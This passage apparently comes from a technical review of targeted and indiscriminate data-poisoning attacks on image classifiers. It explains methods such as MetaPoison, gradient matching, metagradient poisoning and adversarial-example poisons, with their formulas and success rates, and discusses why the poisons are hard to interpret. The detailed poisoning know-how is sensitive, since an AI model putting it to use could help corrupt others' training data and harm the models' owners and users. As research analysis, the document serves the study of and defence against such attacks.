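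Success rates varied a lot around the averages. Some aeroplanes were much easier to attack than others, and the choice of target picture mattered more than the choice of classes. Poisons made on a 20-layer network worked more than 70 per cent of the time on other designs, but poisons made on one of those designs worked much less well on the 20-layer network. The method was also poor at causing general damage, raising the error rate by only a few percentage points when Huang and colleagues changed the goal from one target to errors of every kind.

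The attacker's formula doesn't specify which pattern the poisons should contain, which layers of the network should respond to it, or whether all the poisons should share the same pattern. Later studies of trained networks can examine which features the poisons carry, but some of Huang and colleagues' tests already narrow the possibilities.

In one test, a random 500 poisons from a set of 5,000 made together worked better than 500 made as their own set. The attack therefore can't depend on a precise arrangement that needs every poison, and it seems more likely that each poison shifts the weights slightly on its own. In another test, six sets of poisons made from different random starts affected victims almost equally, so the optimiser finds similarly good solutions each time. The test compared only the poisons' effects, not their pixels, so it doesn't show whether the six sets used the same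 pattern.

Even the loss that the program minimises is an imperfect measure of how well the poisons work. In a run against one aeroplane, the average loss on the surrogates fell from about 9 to 4 in the first 25 updates and then levelled off, but the poisons kept getting more effective against newly trained victims for up to 200 updates. The later updates were improving something that a two-step forecast barely captures, perhaps how well the small pushes add up over a full training run.

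### Matching gradients instead of unrolling

Running 24 surrogates takes a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues estimated that a *MetaPoison* attack requires as much as nearly 9,000 passes of ordinary training. Their own method, Witches' Brew, imitates an attack that the rules forbid, in which the attacker adds the target to the training set with the wrong label and the victim learns the mistake directly. The attacker instead alters permitted pictures so that, together, they produce a gradient in the same direction as the mislabelled target would.

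Write $g_{\text{adv}}$ for the gradient of the target's loss with the wrong label, and $g_i(\Delta_i)$ for the training gradient of poison $i$ after the attacker adds the perturbation $\Delta_i$. The program minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{adv}} \cdot \sum_i g_i(\Delta_i)}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\;\big\|\sum_i g_i(\Delta_i)\big\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the one-weight model at $w = 0.8$, the attacker's gradient is 1.6. The unaltered example has a gradient of $-0.4$, so its $\mathcal{B}$ is 2, while the example at 1.5 has a gradient of 0.6, so its $\mathcal{B}$ is 0. Two gradients over a single weight can only point the same way or in opposite directions, but in a model with millions of weights,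 a poison's gradient usually matches the attacker's partially.

The cosine is closely related to unrolling. The fall in the attacker's loss after one very short step depends on the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them. Geiping and colleagues used only the angle, because gradient lengths vary enormously during training. Their method also holds the surrogate's weights fixed and ignores the clean pictures, so it doesn't have to simulate training. It needs one trained network and about as much time as one pass through the data.

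Using only one surrogate should make overfitting a serious problem, and the poisons did overfit to training without random cropping and flipping. They succeeded in every run against an 18-layer network trained that way, but success dropped to 32.5 per cent when the victim cropped and flipped the pictures. When Geiping and colleagues applied random crops and flips while making the poisons, success rose to 91.25 per cent. Varying the pictures gave much of the protection against overfitting that Huang and colleagues had got by varying the networks.

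In a direct comparison on the 18-layer network, with 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a perturbation limit of 16, gradient matching succeeded 90 per cent of the time and *MetaPoison* 42.5 per cent. The comparison covers only ten targets, and its limit is twice the one for which Huang and colleagues had tuned *MetaPoison*. Variety among the surrogates still mattered when the victim's design was different. On a separate benchmark with a limit of 8, gradient matching succeeded 45 per cent of the time against the design used as the surrogate, but only 8 per cent against VGG11, an older design. Using six surrogates, two of them VGG11 networks, raised the rate on VGG11 to 35 per cent.

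The low computing requirement made larger datasets practical. Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, with *MetaPoison* would take over 500 days on one graphics processor, while their method took less than four hours. With a budget of 0.05 per cent and a limit of 8, they reported 80 per cent success against an 18-layer network trained from scratch. They also tested Google Cloud AutoML with a much looser limit of 32. The attacker's label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs, but came first in only one.

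Huang and colleagues found that looking ahead a single step produced worse poisons, so it is puzzling that gradient matching, which in effect looks no further, did better than their method. The random crops probably help, and ignoring the lengths of the gradients may too. Geiping and colleagues also started from eight random perturbations and kept the best result. The two methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference matters most.

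Gradient matching comes with a proof that if the training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient and the training steps are short enough, every step lowers the attacker's loss, and the weights approach a point where that loss stops changing. At that point, the network may still not give the target the attacker's label. The proof also assumes that the alignment lasts through nearly all of training, but the program creates it for only one set of weights. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during real training runs and found that it stayed positive throughout with poisoned data, but turned negative after the early stages with clean data. The assumption therefore seems reasonable in practice, although the proof doesn't explain why poisons made for one network should keep their alignment in another.

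The formula doesn't specify which pixels should produce the matching gradient. With a single poison and no perturbation limit, the best choice is a copy of the target, which a person could recognise at once. A limit of 8 rules that out, so the optimiser has to find faint changes to other pictures that have a similar effect on the gradient. Many changes might do this, and nothing in the formula favours those that look like the target to a person. The perturbation limit may therefore contribute as much as the optimiser to making these poisons hard to interpret.

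### Exact gradients through a whole training run

Both *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew* treated the exact gradient through a full training run as infeasible to compute for deep networks. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found a practical way to compute it. A metagradient is a gradient through the whole of training, from the final model's performance back to choices made before training began, including the data. Their program works backwards through the run, as back-gradient optimisation does, but it saves the state of training at selected points and repeats the steps between them when it needs the details, rather than trying to undo each step. This takes extra time but saves a great deal of memory.

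An exact gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change to the data. If the final model responds erratically to small changes, the gradient poorly predicts what will happen when the attacker alters a picture by a noticeable amount. Engstrom and colleagues therefore first adjusted the training process so that the final result would vary smoothly with the data.

They then poisoned 1,000 of 40,000 training images, or 2.5 per cent, to make the model less accurate overall. Accuracy fell from 92.4 to 78 per cent with the smoothed training process. When they trained a model in the ordinary way on the same poisoned data, accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent, so the poisons lost nearly a third of their effect when the training process changed. Engstrom and colleagues describe the damage as ten times greater than that of earlier attacks of this kind.

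The result is hard to compare with the 2020 attacks. Engstrom and colleagues changed labels as well as pixels and did not keep the pixel changes small, so their poisons are not clean-label. They also tried to lower overall accuracy instead of attacking one target. Huang and colleagues had lowered overall accuracy by only a few percentage points, but with correct labels and faint perturbations. The experiment shows that an attacker can now compute a gradient through a complete training run and use it to do serious harm. It doesn't test whether exact gradients make better targeted poisons when pixel changes are limited to 8, where overfitting to a single run could be a bigger problem.

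People also use metagradients for defensive work. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2026) used them to design canaries, which are training examples that help an auditor check how much a model reveals about its training data. The auditor adds a random selection of canaries to the training set, then tries to work out from the trained model which ones were added. Optimising the canaries makes the audit more sensitive. Like learned poisons, these canaries are training examples optimised for their effect on the trained model.

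An exact metagradient removes the errors that come from looking only two training steps ahead or matching gradients at one set of weights. It gives the attacker a number for every pixel, showing how the final loss would respond to a small change in that pixel. But it does not group the pixels into patterns or identify what the network learns from them, so an attacker could know how to improve every poison without knowing what the poisons have in common.

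## What has been seen inside networks trained on learned poisons?

The obvious way to find out what learned poisons have in common is to train a network on them and look at where they and the target lie in its feature space. Few researchers seem to have done this for targeted poisons, and the most detailed attempt is still the plots that Huang and colleagues published with their attack in 2020.

### Five poisons, then fifty

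Huang and colleagues' first plot comes from the fine-tuning experiment with five poisons. It uses Shafahi and colleagues' method, which reduces each picture's features to two numbers. The horizontal axis runs from the average position of one class to the average position of the other. The vertical axis is the part of the last layer's class-separating direction that lies at right angles to the horizontal axis. These axes make any movement across the class boundary easy to see.

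Before fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues' poisons did not coincide with the target. Afterwards, the target had crossed the boundary and was classified with the poisons' label. The target also moved when Shafahi and colleagues attacked a whole network, but their poisons started on top of it, which is an obvious explanation for the movement. That explanation does not apply to Huang and colleagues' result, and they concluded that their poisons used "some other mechanism".

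An appendix tracks a successful attack that used 50 poisons on a network trained from scratch. The two classes overlapped at first because the network had not yet learned to tell them apart. Over 200 passes through the data, the classes separated, but the target drifted steadily from its own class to the poisons' class. The poisons tended to lie on the side of their class nearest the target's class.

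Huang and colleagues also plotted the trained network's features layer by layer. In the earlier layers, the poisons lay among pictures of the target's class. They joined their labeled class only in the last of the five layers that extract visual features, and the target moved there with them. The researchers inferred that the poisons had taken on features so similar to the target's that the network could no longer separate the two. The network has to put the poisons in their labeled class, so it puts the target there too.

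The main text and the appendix cover different layers, which may explain why they seem to disagree. The main text emphasizes that the poisons stay out of the target's class, but its plot covers only the features just before the last layer. In the appendix, the poisons are inside that class through most of the network. This suggests a possible candidate for the unnamed mechanism, a partial resemblance that starts in the early layers and falls short of a collision. Whether this also happened in the fine-tuned network is unknown, because the main text's plot leaves out the earlier layers.

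It is also unclear what the resemblance consists of, and Huang and colleagues reasonably still call the mechanism "elusive". They say the resemblance is present at every level, from edges and patches of colour to more abstract features. They then infer from the late move to the poisons' class that the poisons carry mainly abstract features. If so, it is odd that the poisons already lay among the target's class in the first layer.

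### What two axes can hide

A network may describe each picture with thousands of numbers, but a plot of this kind keeps only two, so pictures that are far apart can appear close together. Suppose the features consist of three numbers and the plot shows the first two. A poison at (1, 2, 0) and a target at (1, 2, 9) would appear as a single point, although they are 9 units apart. Pictures are always at least as far apart as they appear in the plot. A poison at (4, 6, 0) appears 5 units away from a target at (1, 2, 0), and changing the third number could not bring them any closer.

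A gap in the plot therefore shows a real separation, but an overlap may not mean that the points are really close. The gaps show that the five poisons certainly did not collide with their target, and that the 50 poisons differed from ordinary pictures of their own class in the early layers. It is less certain that the 50 poisons were close to the target's class, especially as the two classes are poorly separated in the first layer.

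The horizontal axis also measures resemblance to the average picture of a class. A poisoned dog image that moves along it has become more like a typical bird, but not necessarily more like the bird the attacker chose. The gradient-matching attack gives better evidence that poisons carry something specific to the target. When Geiping and colleagues spread a fixed poison budget of 1 per cent over several targets from the same class, success fell from 90 per cent for one target to 65 per cent for two and 36 per cent for four. If the poisons had carried features of the whole class, adding targets from that class should have reduced success only slightly.

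Distances measured in the full feature space avoid the problem with plots. In their 2020 draft, Huang and colleagues averaged the distance between poisons and target in trained victim networks, for several pairs of classes, and called it substantial. This covers more attacks than a single plot, but the draft gives no distance for unaltered pictures to compare it with. Geiping and colleagues measured how far 2,000 of their own poisons lay from the target and from the centre of the poisons' class. They found no collision either, and their poisons were spread out much like clean pictures. This doesn't fit well with the appendix to *MetaPoison*, where the poisons were shifted towards the target's class. However, the attacks and networks were different, so both observations may be correct.

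### Attacks that resemblance cannot explain

Huang and colleagues ran two attacks with goals other than giving the target the poisons' label, and in both the target received a different label. If poisons work because they resemble the target, it should have received the poisons' label.

One attack in the 2020 draft uses altered images of cars to make a network label a deer a "horse". If the attack worked by making the cars resemble the deer, the network should have labeled the deer a "car" instead. The attack's success rate comes from tests on ten pairs of classes, with eight victim networks for each pair.

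In self-concealment, a person might submit altered photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system to avoid being identified. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of attack by altering pictures of birds, keeping the label "bird", and trying to make the network give a chosen bird any other label. All 20 victim networks got the chosen bird wrong, even though poisons that resembled it should have strengthened the correct answer. The same attack on an aeroplane succeeded 95 per cent of the time. The wrong answers were spread over several classes, and no class was clearly the most common. The poisons had apparently removed the network's basis for choosing the right label without steering it towards any particular wrong one.

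Self-concealment may have a fairly simple explanation. The poisoning budget was 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, which covered every bird in the training set, so the network never saw an unaltered bird. It might have learned to recognise birds partly by a pattern in the poisons that the target lacked. If so, it should have misclassified other unaltered birds more often too, but Huang and colleagues don't report its accuracy on them.

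The examples of the deer and the concealed bird suggest that resemblance explains at most the standard attack. Given a different goal, the same program seems to find a different way for the training pictures to affect the target, so there may be no single mechanism.

Huang and colleagues also spread 5,000 poisons evenly over all ten classes. They wanted a way to attack datasets with many classes, since each class makes up only 0.1 per cent of a balanced set of 1,000 classes. Victims gave the target bird the intended label 40 to 50 per cent of the time, averaged over nine possible labels with 60 victims for each. When the intended label was "dog", 500 of the poisons were dogs, which is enough for an ordinary attack to succeed much of the time. The other 4,500, which included altered ships and frogs, may have added little. Repeating the attack without the 500 dogs would show whether the other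 poisons helped.

### What gradient alignment explains

An explanation by gradients can cover all of these attacks, because it requires only a rough match between the poison's gradient and the attacker's. For the weights of the last layer, the product of the two gradients has a simple form:

$$g_p \cdot g_t = (e_p \cdot e_t)\,(f_p \cdot f_t)$$

Here $f_p$ and $f_t$ are the features of the poison and the target. The errors $e_p$ and $e_t$ list the probability that the network gives to each label, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the poison's own label in $e_p$ and of the label the attacker wants for the target in $e_t$.

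In an ordinary attack, both of these labels might be "dog". If the poison and the target have the same features, the network makes the same errors on both, and the two gradients are identical. Feature collision is therefore a special case of gradient alignment. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) also makes this connection. The gradients for earlier layers can align even if the features just before the last layer are far apart, so an attack can succeed without a collision.

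The formula also helps explain self-concealment. In many image networks the features are never negative, so $f_p \cdot f_t$ cannot be negative either. When the network trains on any picture labelled "bird", the change to the last layer therefore either raises the target's "bird" score or leaves it unchanged. In this layer, a poisoned bird can help the attacker only by raising the score less than the original picture would have. Any stronger effect must come from changes to the earlier layers, which alter the target's features.

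Alignment also explains the slow drift in the plots. Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks at each of three poison levels, all with the same target, and recorded a loss that falls below zero when the attack succeeds. The loss started at about the same value in all three groups. It then rose to about 12 in the clean networks, fell to about −6 in those with 5 per cent of the data poisoned, and hovered around zero in those with 0.5 per cent. The groups moved apart gradually, as expected if each poison adds a small push toward the attacker's goal whenever it appears in a batch.

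None of this identifies the features that produce the alignment. Gradients can contain recognisable content, though. Geiping and colleagues note that earlier work used the same cosine measure to reconstruct private training pictures from their gradients. A set of poisons that closely matches the target's gradient might therefore contain a good deal of information about the target, spread across hundreds of slightly altered pictures.

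### Do the poisons work together?

If the information is divided up in this way, the poisons might depend on one another. A test by Huang and colleagues is evidence against this, because 500 poisons taken from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 made as their own set. The test used one target bird and the same 500 dog photographs both times. They repeated each procedure six times and trained 300 victims on every set.

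While the program was adjusting the larger set, an average batch of 125 pictures contained about a dozen poisons. The victim networks were trained with only one or two per batch, which should have weakened poisons that relied on one another. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger set did better because more adjustable pixels make it easier for the program to find good solutions.

Geiping and colleagues got a similar result on ImageNet. They removed a random half of the victim's training data, including half the poisons, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. After they removed 70 per cent, it succeeded in three of five.

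Poisons that act singly can still contribute unequally. Yang and colleagues tried different combinations from a set of 500 gradient-matching poisons to find the smallest group that could make an attack work on a network trained from scratch. About 8 per cent, or 40 pictures, were enough, and the attack failed without them. This fits the test with 5,000 poisons. If 8 per cent of those were effective, a typical tenth would contain about 40 effective poisons, the same number as a separate set of 500. The 8 per cent figure is probably rough, since training is partly random and a search through many combinations can favour lucky ones. When the victim retrained only the last layer, about 90 per cent of the poisons were effective.

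Yang and colleagues think the difference depends on the starting photograph. For some photographs, small changes to the pixels change the gradient sharply, which lets the program match the target's gradient within the perturbation limit, while for others they barely change it. Matching is easier when only the last layer is trained, because the gradient then contains far fewer numbers.

They also tracked the effective poisons during training. At different times these lay within their own class, within the target's class or on the border between them. Their gradients grew more similar to the target's but remained unlike one another. This sounds contradictory, but it is normal in a space with many dimensions. Suppose each poison's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's and the poisons have nothing else in common. The cosine between any two of them is then only $0.3^2$, or 0.09. If 40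 such gradients of equal length are added together, the parts that they share with the target add up while the rest largely cancels out:

$$\frac{40 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{(40 \times 0.3)^2 + 40 \times (1 - 0.3^2)}} \approx 0.89$$

Each poison matches the target only weakly, but the sum points almost exactly where the attacker wants. These invented numbers illustrate how an attack can be strong without any one picture containing an obvious trace of it. Someone who studied the poisons one at a time could miss what they have in common.

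Yang and colleagues tested their account by repeatedly dropping pictures with isolated gradients during training. Across 100 poisoned datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 45 to 1 per cent, which supports the idea that these pictures make the attack work. However, this also removed clean pictures, and accuracy on ordinary test images fell from about 95 to 90 per cent.

### Why some targets are easier

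Whether an attack succeeds may depend partly on the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching against 100 images of aeroplanes, trying each of the nine possible wrong labels. The attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average. In 59 per cent of cases it worked in all eight trials, but in 17 per cent it worked less than 40 per cent of the time.

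To predict which targets would resist the attack, the researchers trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 passes each and recorded how often each network classified the target correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time against the 50 aeroplanes that the networks classified most steadily, and 94 per cent of the time against the 50 they classified least steadily. A network's confidence at the end of training could not replace this measure. In one comparison, a group of less steady targets had slightly higher final confidence than the steadiest group, yet the attack succeeded against them about twice as often.

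This suggests that learned poisons often exploit uncertainty that clean training already reveals. But the contrast comes from comparing the most and least steady targets. Among 200 aeroplanes chosen at random, the correlation between steadiness and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so steadiness is a poor predictor of success for a typical target. Some of the least steady targets also need little or no poisoning. In about one in eight combinations of target and label, the clean model already gave the attacker's label, and Xu and colleagues had to exclude these from a more detailed analysis.

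The pattern also did not hold on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where the least steady targets were the hardest to poison in three of four comparisons. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training pictures per class, which makes a network's progress too erratic to be informative.

### Tracing a wrong answer back to the data

Data attribution starts from a network's mistake and estimates which training examples caused it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) applies a recent version of influence functions to poisoned models to find the training examples that contribute most to their odd predictions. Such estimates are often less reliable for complex models. Even a perfect estimate would only identify the pictures responsible, and someone would still have to work out what in them mattered.

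Researchers still tend to describe targeted poisons by what the attacker's program optimises. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, distinguishes three attacks by whether they make features collide, surround the target in feature space or align gradients. These descriptions cover how to make a poison but not which visual patterns a network learns from it.

Circuit analysis, which traces an answer through a network's individual neurons and connections, could fill some of this gap. Gu and colleagues did a simple version when they found neurons that responded only to the *BadNets* patch. For learned poisons, a researcher could find the neurons that respond differently to the target after poisoning, then remove parts of the perturbations to see which ones cause the change. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a study of a learned targeted poison.

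## How far does the comparison with adversarial examples hold?

*MetaPoison* compared learned poisons with adversarial examples and suggested that neither is easy to interpret. Researchers have studied adversarial examples much more closely than targeted poisons, so if the two work alike, that research could help explain why people can't interpret the poisons. The comparison holds well for poisons that spoil a whole training set, but less well for poisons aimed at a single image.

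### Fooling a model that has finished training

An adversarial example fools a network whose weights no longer change. To make one, the attacker computes how each pixel affects the loss, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y;\,\theta))\big)$$

The operator $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any pixel that has passed the perturbation limit back within it. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead.

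A toy model used by Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, shows how changes that hardly matter individually can add up. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature that averages $y$, and many weak features that average a small fraction of $y$. Suppose there are 300 weak features that average $0.1y$, and every feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of one third. The best classifier multiplies each feature by its average strength, adds up the results and checks the sign. For an example labelled +1, the total averages

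$$1 \times 1 + 300 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 4$$

and the noise almost never makes it negative. Now an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 against the label. The strong feature still averages 0.8, but the weak ones change sign:

$$1 \times 0.8 + 300 \times 0.1 \times (-0.1) = -2.2$$

The classifier gets nearly every example wrong. A classifier that used only the strong feature would still get about 99 per cent right.

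### Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image collections contain many features like the weak ones in the toy model. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

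$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the toy model, the attack lowers a weak feature's average agreement with the label from 0.1 to −0.1, so the feature is non-robust. The strong feature's agreement only falls from 1 to 0.8. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it.

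To test whether such features help with ordinary pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 picture, chose another class for it, perturbed the picture until a trained network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A person might see a dog labelled "cat", with the faint perturbation as the only evidence for "cat". The researchers then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on clean, correctly labelled ones.

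When the new classes were chosen at random, the networks classified 63.3 per cent of the clean test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and about 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, the new class depended on the old one, so that all the dogs might be labelled as cats. The visible content of the pictures then predicted the new labels perfectly in training, but a network that relied on it would misclassify the test pictures. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9 per cent with random classes and 64.4 per cent in the harder version.

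The harder version, in which every dog is relabeled as a cat, is more convincing. With random labels, a perturbation might carry a little visible evidence for the new class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work that found a small leak of this kind. In the harder version, any use of the visible dog should lower the test score. The toy model gives the same result. Reversing the label of every perturbed example makes the weak features agree with the new labels and the strong one disagree. A classifier trained on these examples scores $-0.8 + 3 = 2.2$ on an average clean example with the label +1, and it classifies nearly all such examples correctly.

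Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect an explanation of a model to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This may be one reason learned poisons are opaque. An optimiser searching for faint changes that work will tend to find the features that faint changes can control, and people don't use those features to recognise things. But the experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention a researcher who built adversarial examples that exploit no such features. Those examples did not transfer to other networks, and networks could not learn to classify from them.

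### Spoiling a training set with adversarial examples

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, connected the two kinds of attack directly. They wanted to make a training set useless to anyone who trains on it. Solving the two-level problem for this goal would have meant simulating training, so they replaced it with a simpler one. They trained a surrogate on clean data, fixed its weights $\theta^*$, and turned every training picture into an adversarial example against it:

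$$\max_{\Delta}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta^*\big)$$

They kept the original labels $y_i$. In a second, class-targeted version, the program pushed every picture from one class towards the same wrong class $g(y_i)$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(x_i + \Delta_i,\, g(y_i);\, \theta^*\big)$$

Neither formula includes a model trained on the poisons, so these are not learned poisons in the strict sense. Fowl and colleagues guessed that pictures which fool a finished network would also mislead a new one trained on them, and this is how the poisons are meant to work. But an optimiser still produces the perturbations, and they look as meaningless as those of a learned poison.

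An 18-layer network trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached an accuracy of 94.56 per cent. When Fowl and colleagues trained it on the poisoned version, with a perturbation limit of 8, it reached 6.25 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52 per cent, so the damage depends on the pattern of the perturbation. Four other network designs reached between 6 and 11 per cent, although the poisons were made using a single 18-layer surrogate.

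On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 66.56 to 36.63 per cent with the first version of the attack and to 1.45 per cent with the class-targeted version. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the first version pushes most pictures towards only a few of the 1,000 classes. The perturbations then do little to distinguish the classes, so the network can ignore them.

The victims classified 99.99 per cent of the poisoned training pictures correctly, but only about 6 per cent of the clean originals. The toy model shows why accuracy can fall below chance. If a classifier trains on the perturbed examples with their original labels, it learns that the weak features count against the label. On an average clean example labelled +1, its total is $0.8 \times 1 + 300 \times (-0.1) \times 0.1 = -2.2$, the same number as before, because the training and test data have changed places. Fowl and colleagues describe this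 symmetry in real networks, where the clean pictures are adversarial examples for a network trained on the poisons.

### The relabelling test

If this explanation is right, the poisoned pictures contain useful information but have the wrong labels, so correcting the labels should make them usable for training again. Fowl and colleagues relabelled each poisoned picture with the class the surrogate assigned to it, so a dog pushed towards "cat" was labelled "cat". Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 6.25 per cent to between 76 and 79 per cent, depending on whether they used a single label or the surrogate's probabilities for all ten classes.

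The surrogate's labels might also have helped by conveying some information about the surrogate's decision boundaries. To check this, Fowl and colleagues used the surrogate to label photographs of house numbers, which contain nothing from any CIFAR-10 class, and trained a new network on them. The new network reached only 30 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so boundary information explains some of the recovery, but far from all of it.

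The network's mistakes also fit the explanation. When the attack had pushed dogs towards "cat", victims trained with the original labels classified clean cats as dogs. In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues changed each image's label to the class the attack had pushed it towards, and removed every picture of a cat. The network still learned to recognise clean cats. The attack had pushed each class towards the one three places later in CIFAR-10's list, so the network must have learned about cats mainly from perturbed aeroplanes. Poisons made with a surrogate trained to resist adversarial examples left accuracy at about 82 per cent. Such a surrogate relies less on non-robust features, so it is a poor source of them.

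These results give a partial understanding in terms of naming, prediction and rebuilding. Someone who has the surrogate can predict which classes the victim will confuse and test the prediction by changing the labels, but still can't identify which pixels in an aeroplane image mean "cat".

### Why did the same idea fail elsewhere?

A few months earlier, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), who are not the *MetaPoison* group, had reported in *Unlearnable Examples* that adversarial examples do not work as poisons. They also perturbed all of CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 and used an 18-layer surrogate. They made a separate adversarial perturbation for each picture in 20 steps, but networks trained on the result still learned to classify clean pictures. A single perturbation shared by a whole class worked better and kept the victim's accuracy at or below 50 per cent throughout training.

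*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compares the two results and points to the number of steps as an explanation, since Fowl and colleagues used 250. Fowl and colleagues' own tests partly support this. Accuracy was 6.25 per cent with 250 steps, 9.87 per cent with 100 and 16.53 per cent with 50. But 50 steps still ruined the training set, and even a one-step attack lowered accuracy to about 76 per cent, so the number of steps alone probably doesn't explain why 20 steps did almost nothing.

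Consistency may matter as well. An attack that only tries to raise the loss can push some dogs towards "cat" and others towards "horse", depending on the random perturbation it starts from. Fowl and colleagues found that some poisons made this way performed much worse than others, and say their published figures come from one of the better sets. They recommend the class-targeted version because it is more stable. The success of class-wide perturbations in *Unlearnable Examples* also suggests that it helps if all the pictures with one label carry the same kind of pattern. Neither paper starts from the other's settings and changes these factors one at a time, so the disagreement isn't fully settled. Still, Tao and colleagues report that adversarial perturbations were also very effective poisons in their earlier work, so the failure probably reflects how *Unlearnable Examples* made the perturbations.

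Huang, Ma and colleagues instead proposed perturbing each picture to make the correct label easier to predict, which is the opposite of what an adversarial attack does. The network then has little left to learn. Training on these pictures reduced the 18-layer network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 to about 20 per cent.

The toy model can't explain this result. In that model, a classifier trained on examples with every feature shifted by 0.2 towards the correct label still gets nearly all clean examples right. Real networks apparently learn to rely on the added pattern and make little use of the picture, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that such patterns are often simple enough for a linear model to recognise. Two poisons can therefore look equally meaningless to a person, be equally faint and do similar damage, yet work for different reasons, and the comparison with adversarial examples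 covers only one of those reasons.

### A network that can correct itself

An attacker who makes an adversarial example can immediately test whether it fools the network. When a poisoning victim trains from scratch, the attacker has no finished network to test the poison on and doesn't know the random weights from which training will start.

The victim's weights also change as it trains on the poison. An adversarial example exploits a flaw in a fixed network, but training on a poison can remove the flaw that the poison exploits. This happened with Shafahi and colleagues' frog image, which was in effect a correctly labelled adversarial example.

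Defenders use the same principle in adversarial training. At every step, the program makes new adversarial examples against the current network and trains the network on them with their correct labels, which makes it less sensitive to faint changes. Fowl and colleagues' victims also trained on adversarial examples with correct labels, but a poison's perturbation stays fixed. Fowl and colleagues explain that the victim can therefore fit that particular pattern without learning to ignore similar ones. When they applied adversarial training to their class-targeted poisons, accuracy recovered to 83 per cent.

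These poisons also depend on covering nearly all the data. When a tenth of CIFAR-10 was left clean, a network trained on the mixture reached 85.34 per cent accuracy, slightly more than the 82.30 per cent reached by training on the clean tenth alone. The network learned what cats look like from the clean pictures, and the misleading ones could not undo that. Targeted poisons can work with much less coverage. *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew* left 99 per cent of the data clean and still changed the network's answer on a chosen picture.

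The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't fit targeted poisons very well either, because such a feature has to predict labels across the whole dataset. Geiping and colleagues' tests with several targets suggest that the poisons carry something specific to each target. A pattern that occurs in only one photograph of a bird can't be useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't help predict the labels of other bird photographs. A targeted poison might instead use an unusual combination of non-robust features that the target has. This is plausible, but the relabelling test can't confirm it because it was designed for whole classes.

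The comparison with adversarial examples gives a good reason why people can't interpret faint perturbations in general, but it doesn't explain how a small number of them change a model's prediction for one target.

### Are the patterns real features?

Researchers still disagree about what adversarial perturbations contain, and the answer affects what we can hope to find in a poison. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that a feature can predict labels without describing the picture. A backdoor patch does this. They argue that a real feature should also help networks that learn in other ways, and they tested three kinds of self-supervised learning, which uses pictures without labels. One learns to match altered copies of a picture, another fills in missing patches, and the third removes noise.

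They made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, and trained networks on each using several methods. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal activations and compared its accuracy with what the same training method achieves on ordinary pictures. With robust features, every method kept at least 79 per cent of its usual accuracy. With non-robust features, the worst method kept 31 per cent. On a set of small ImageNet pictures with non-robust features, training with labels kept about 65 per cent of its usual accuracy, but the noise-removing method kept only 14 per cent.

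Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and they found that adversarial examples made for one way of learning rarely fool networks trained in another. If the same applies to poisons, a victim who first trains on unlabelled pictures might be harder to attack. If a perturbed aeroplane contains no real "catness", looking for it won't help a person interpret the perturbation.

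### More features than dimensions

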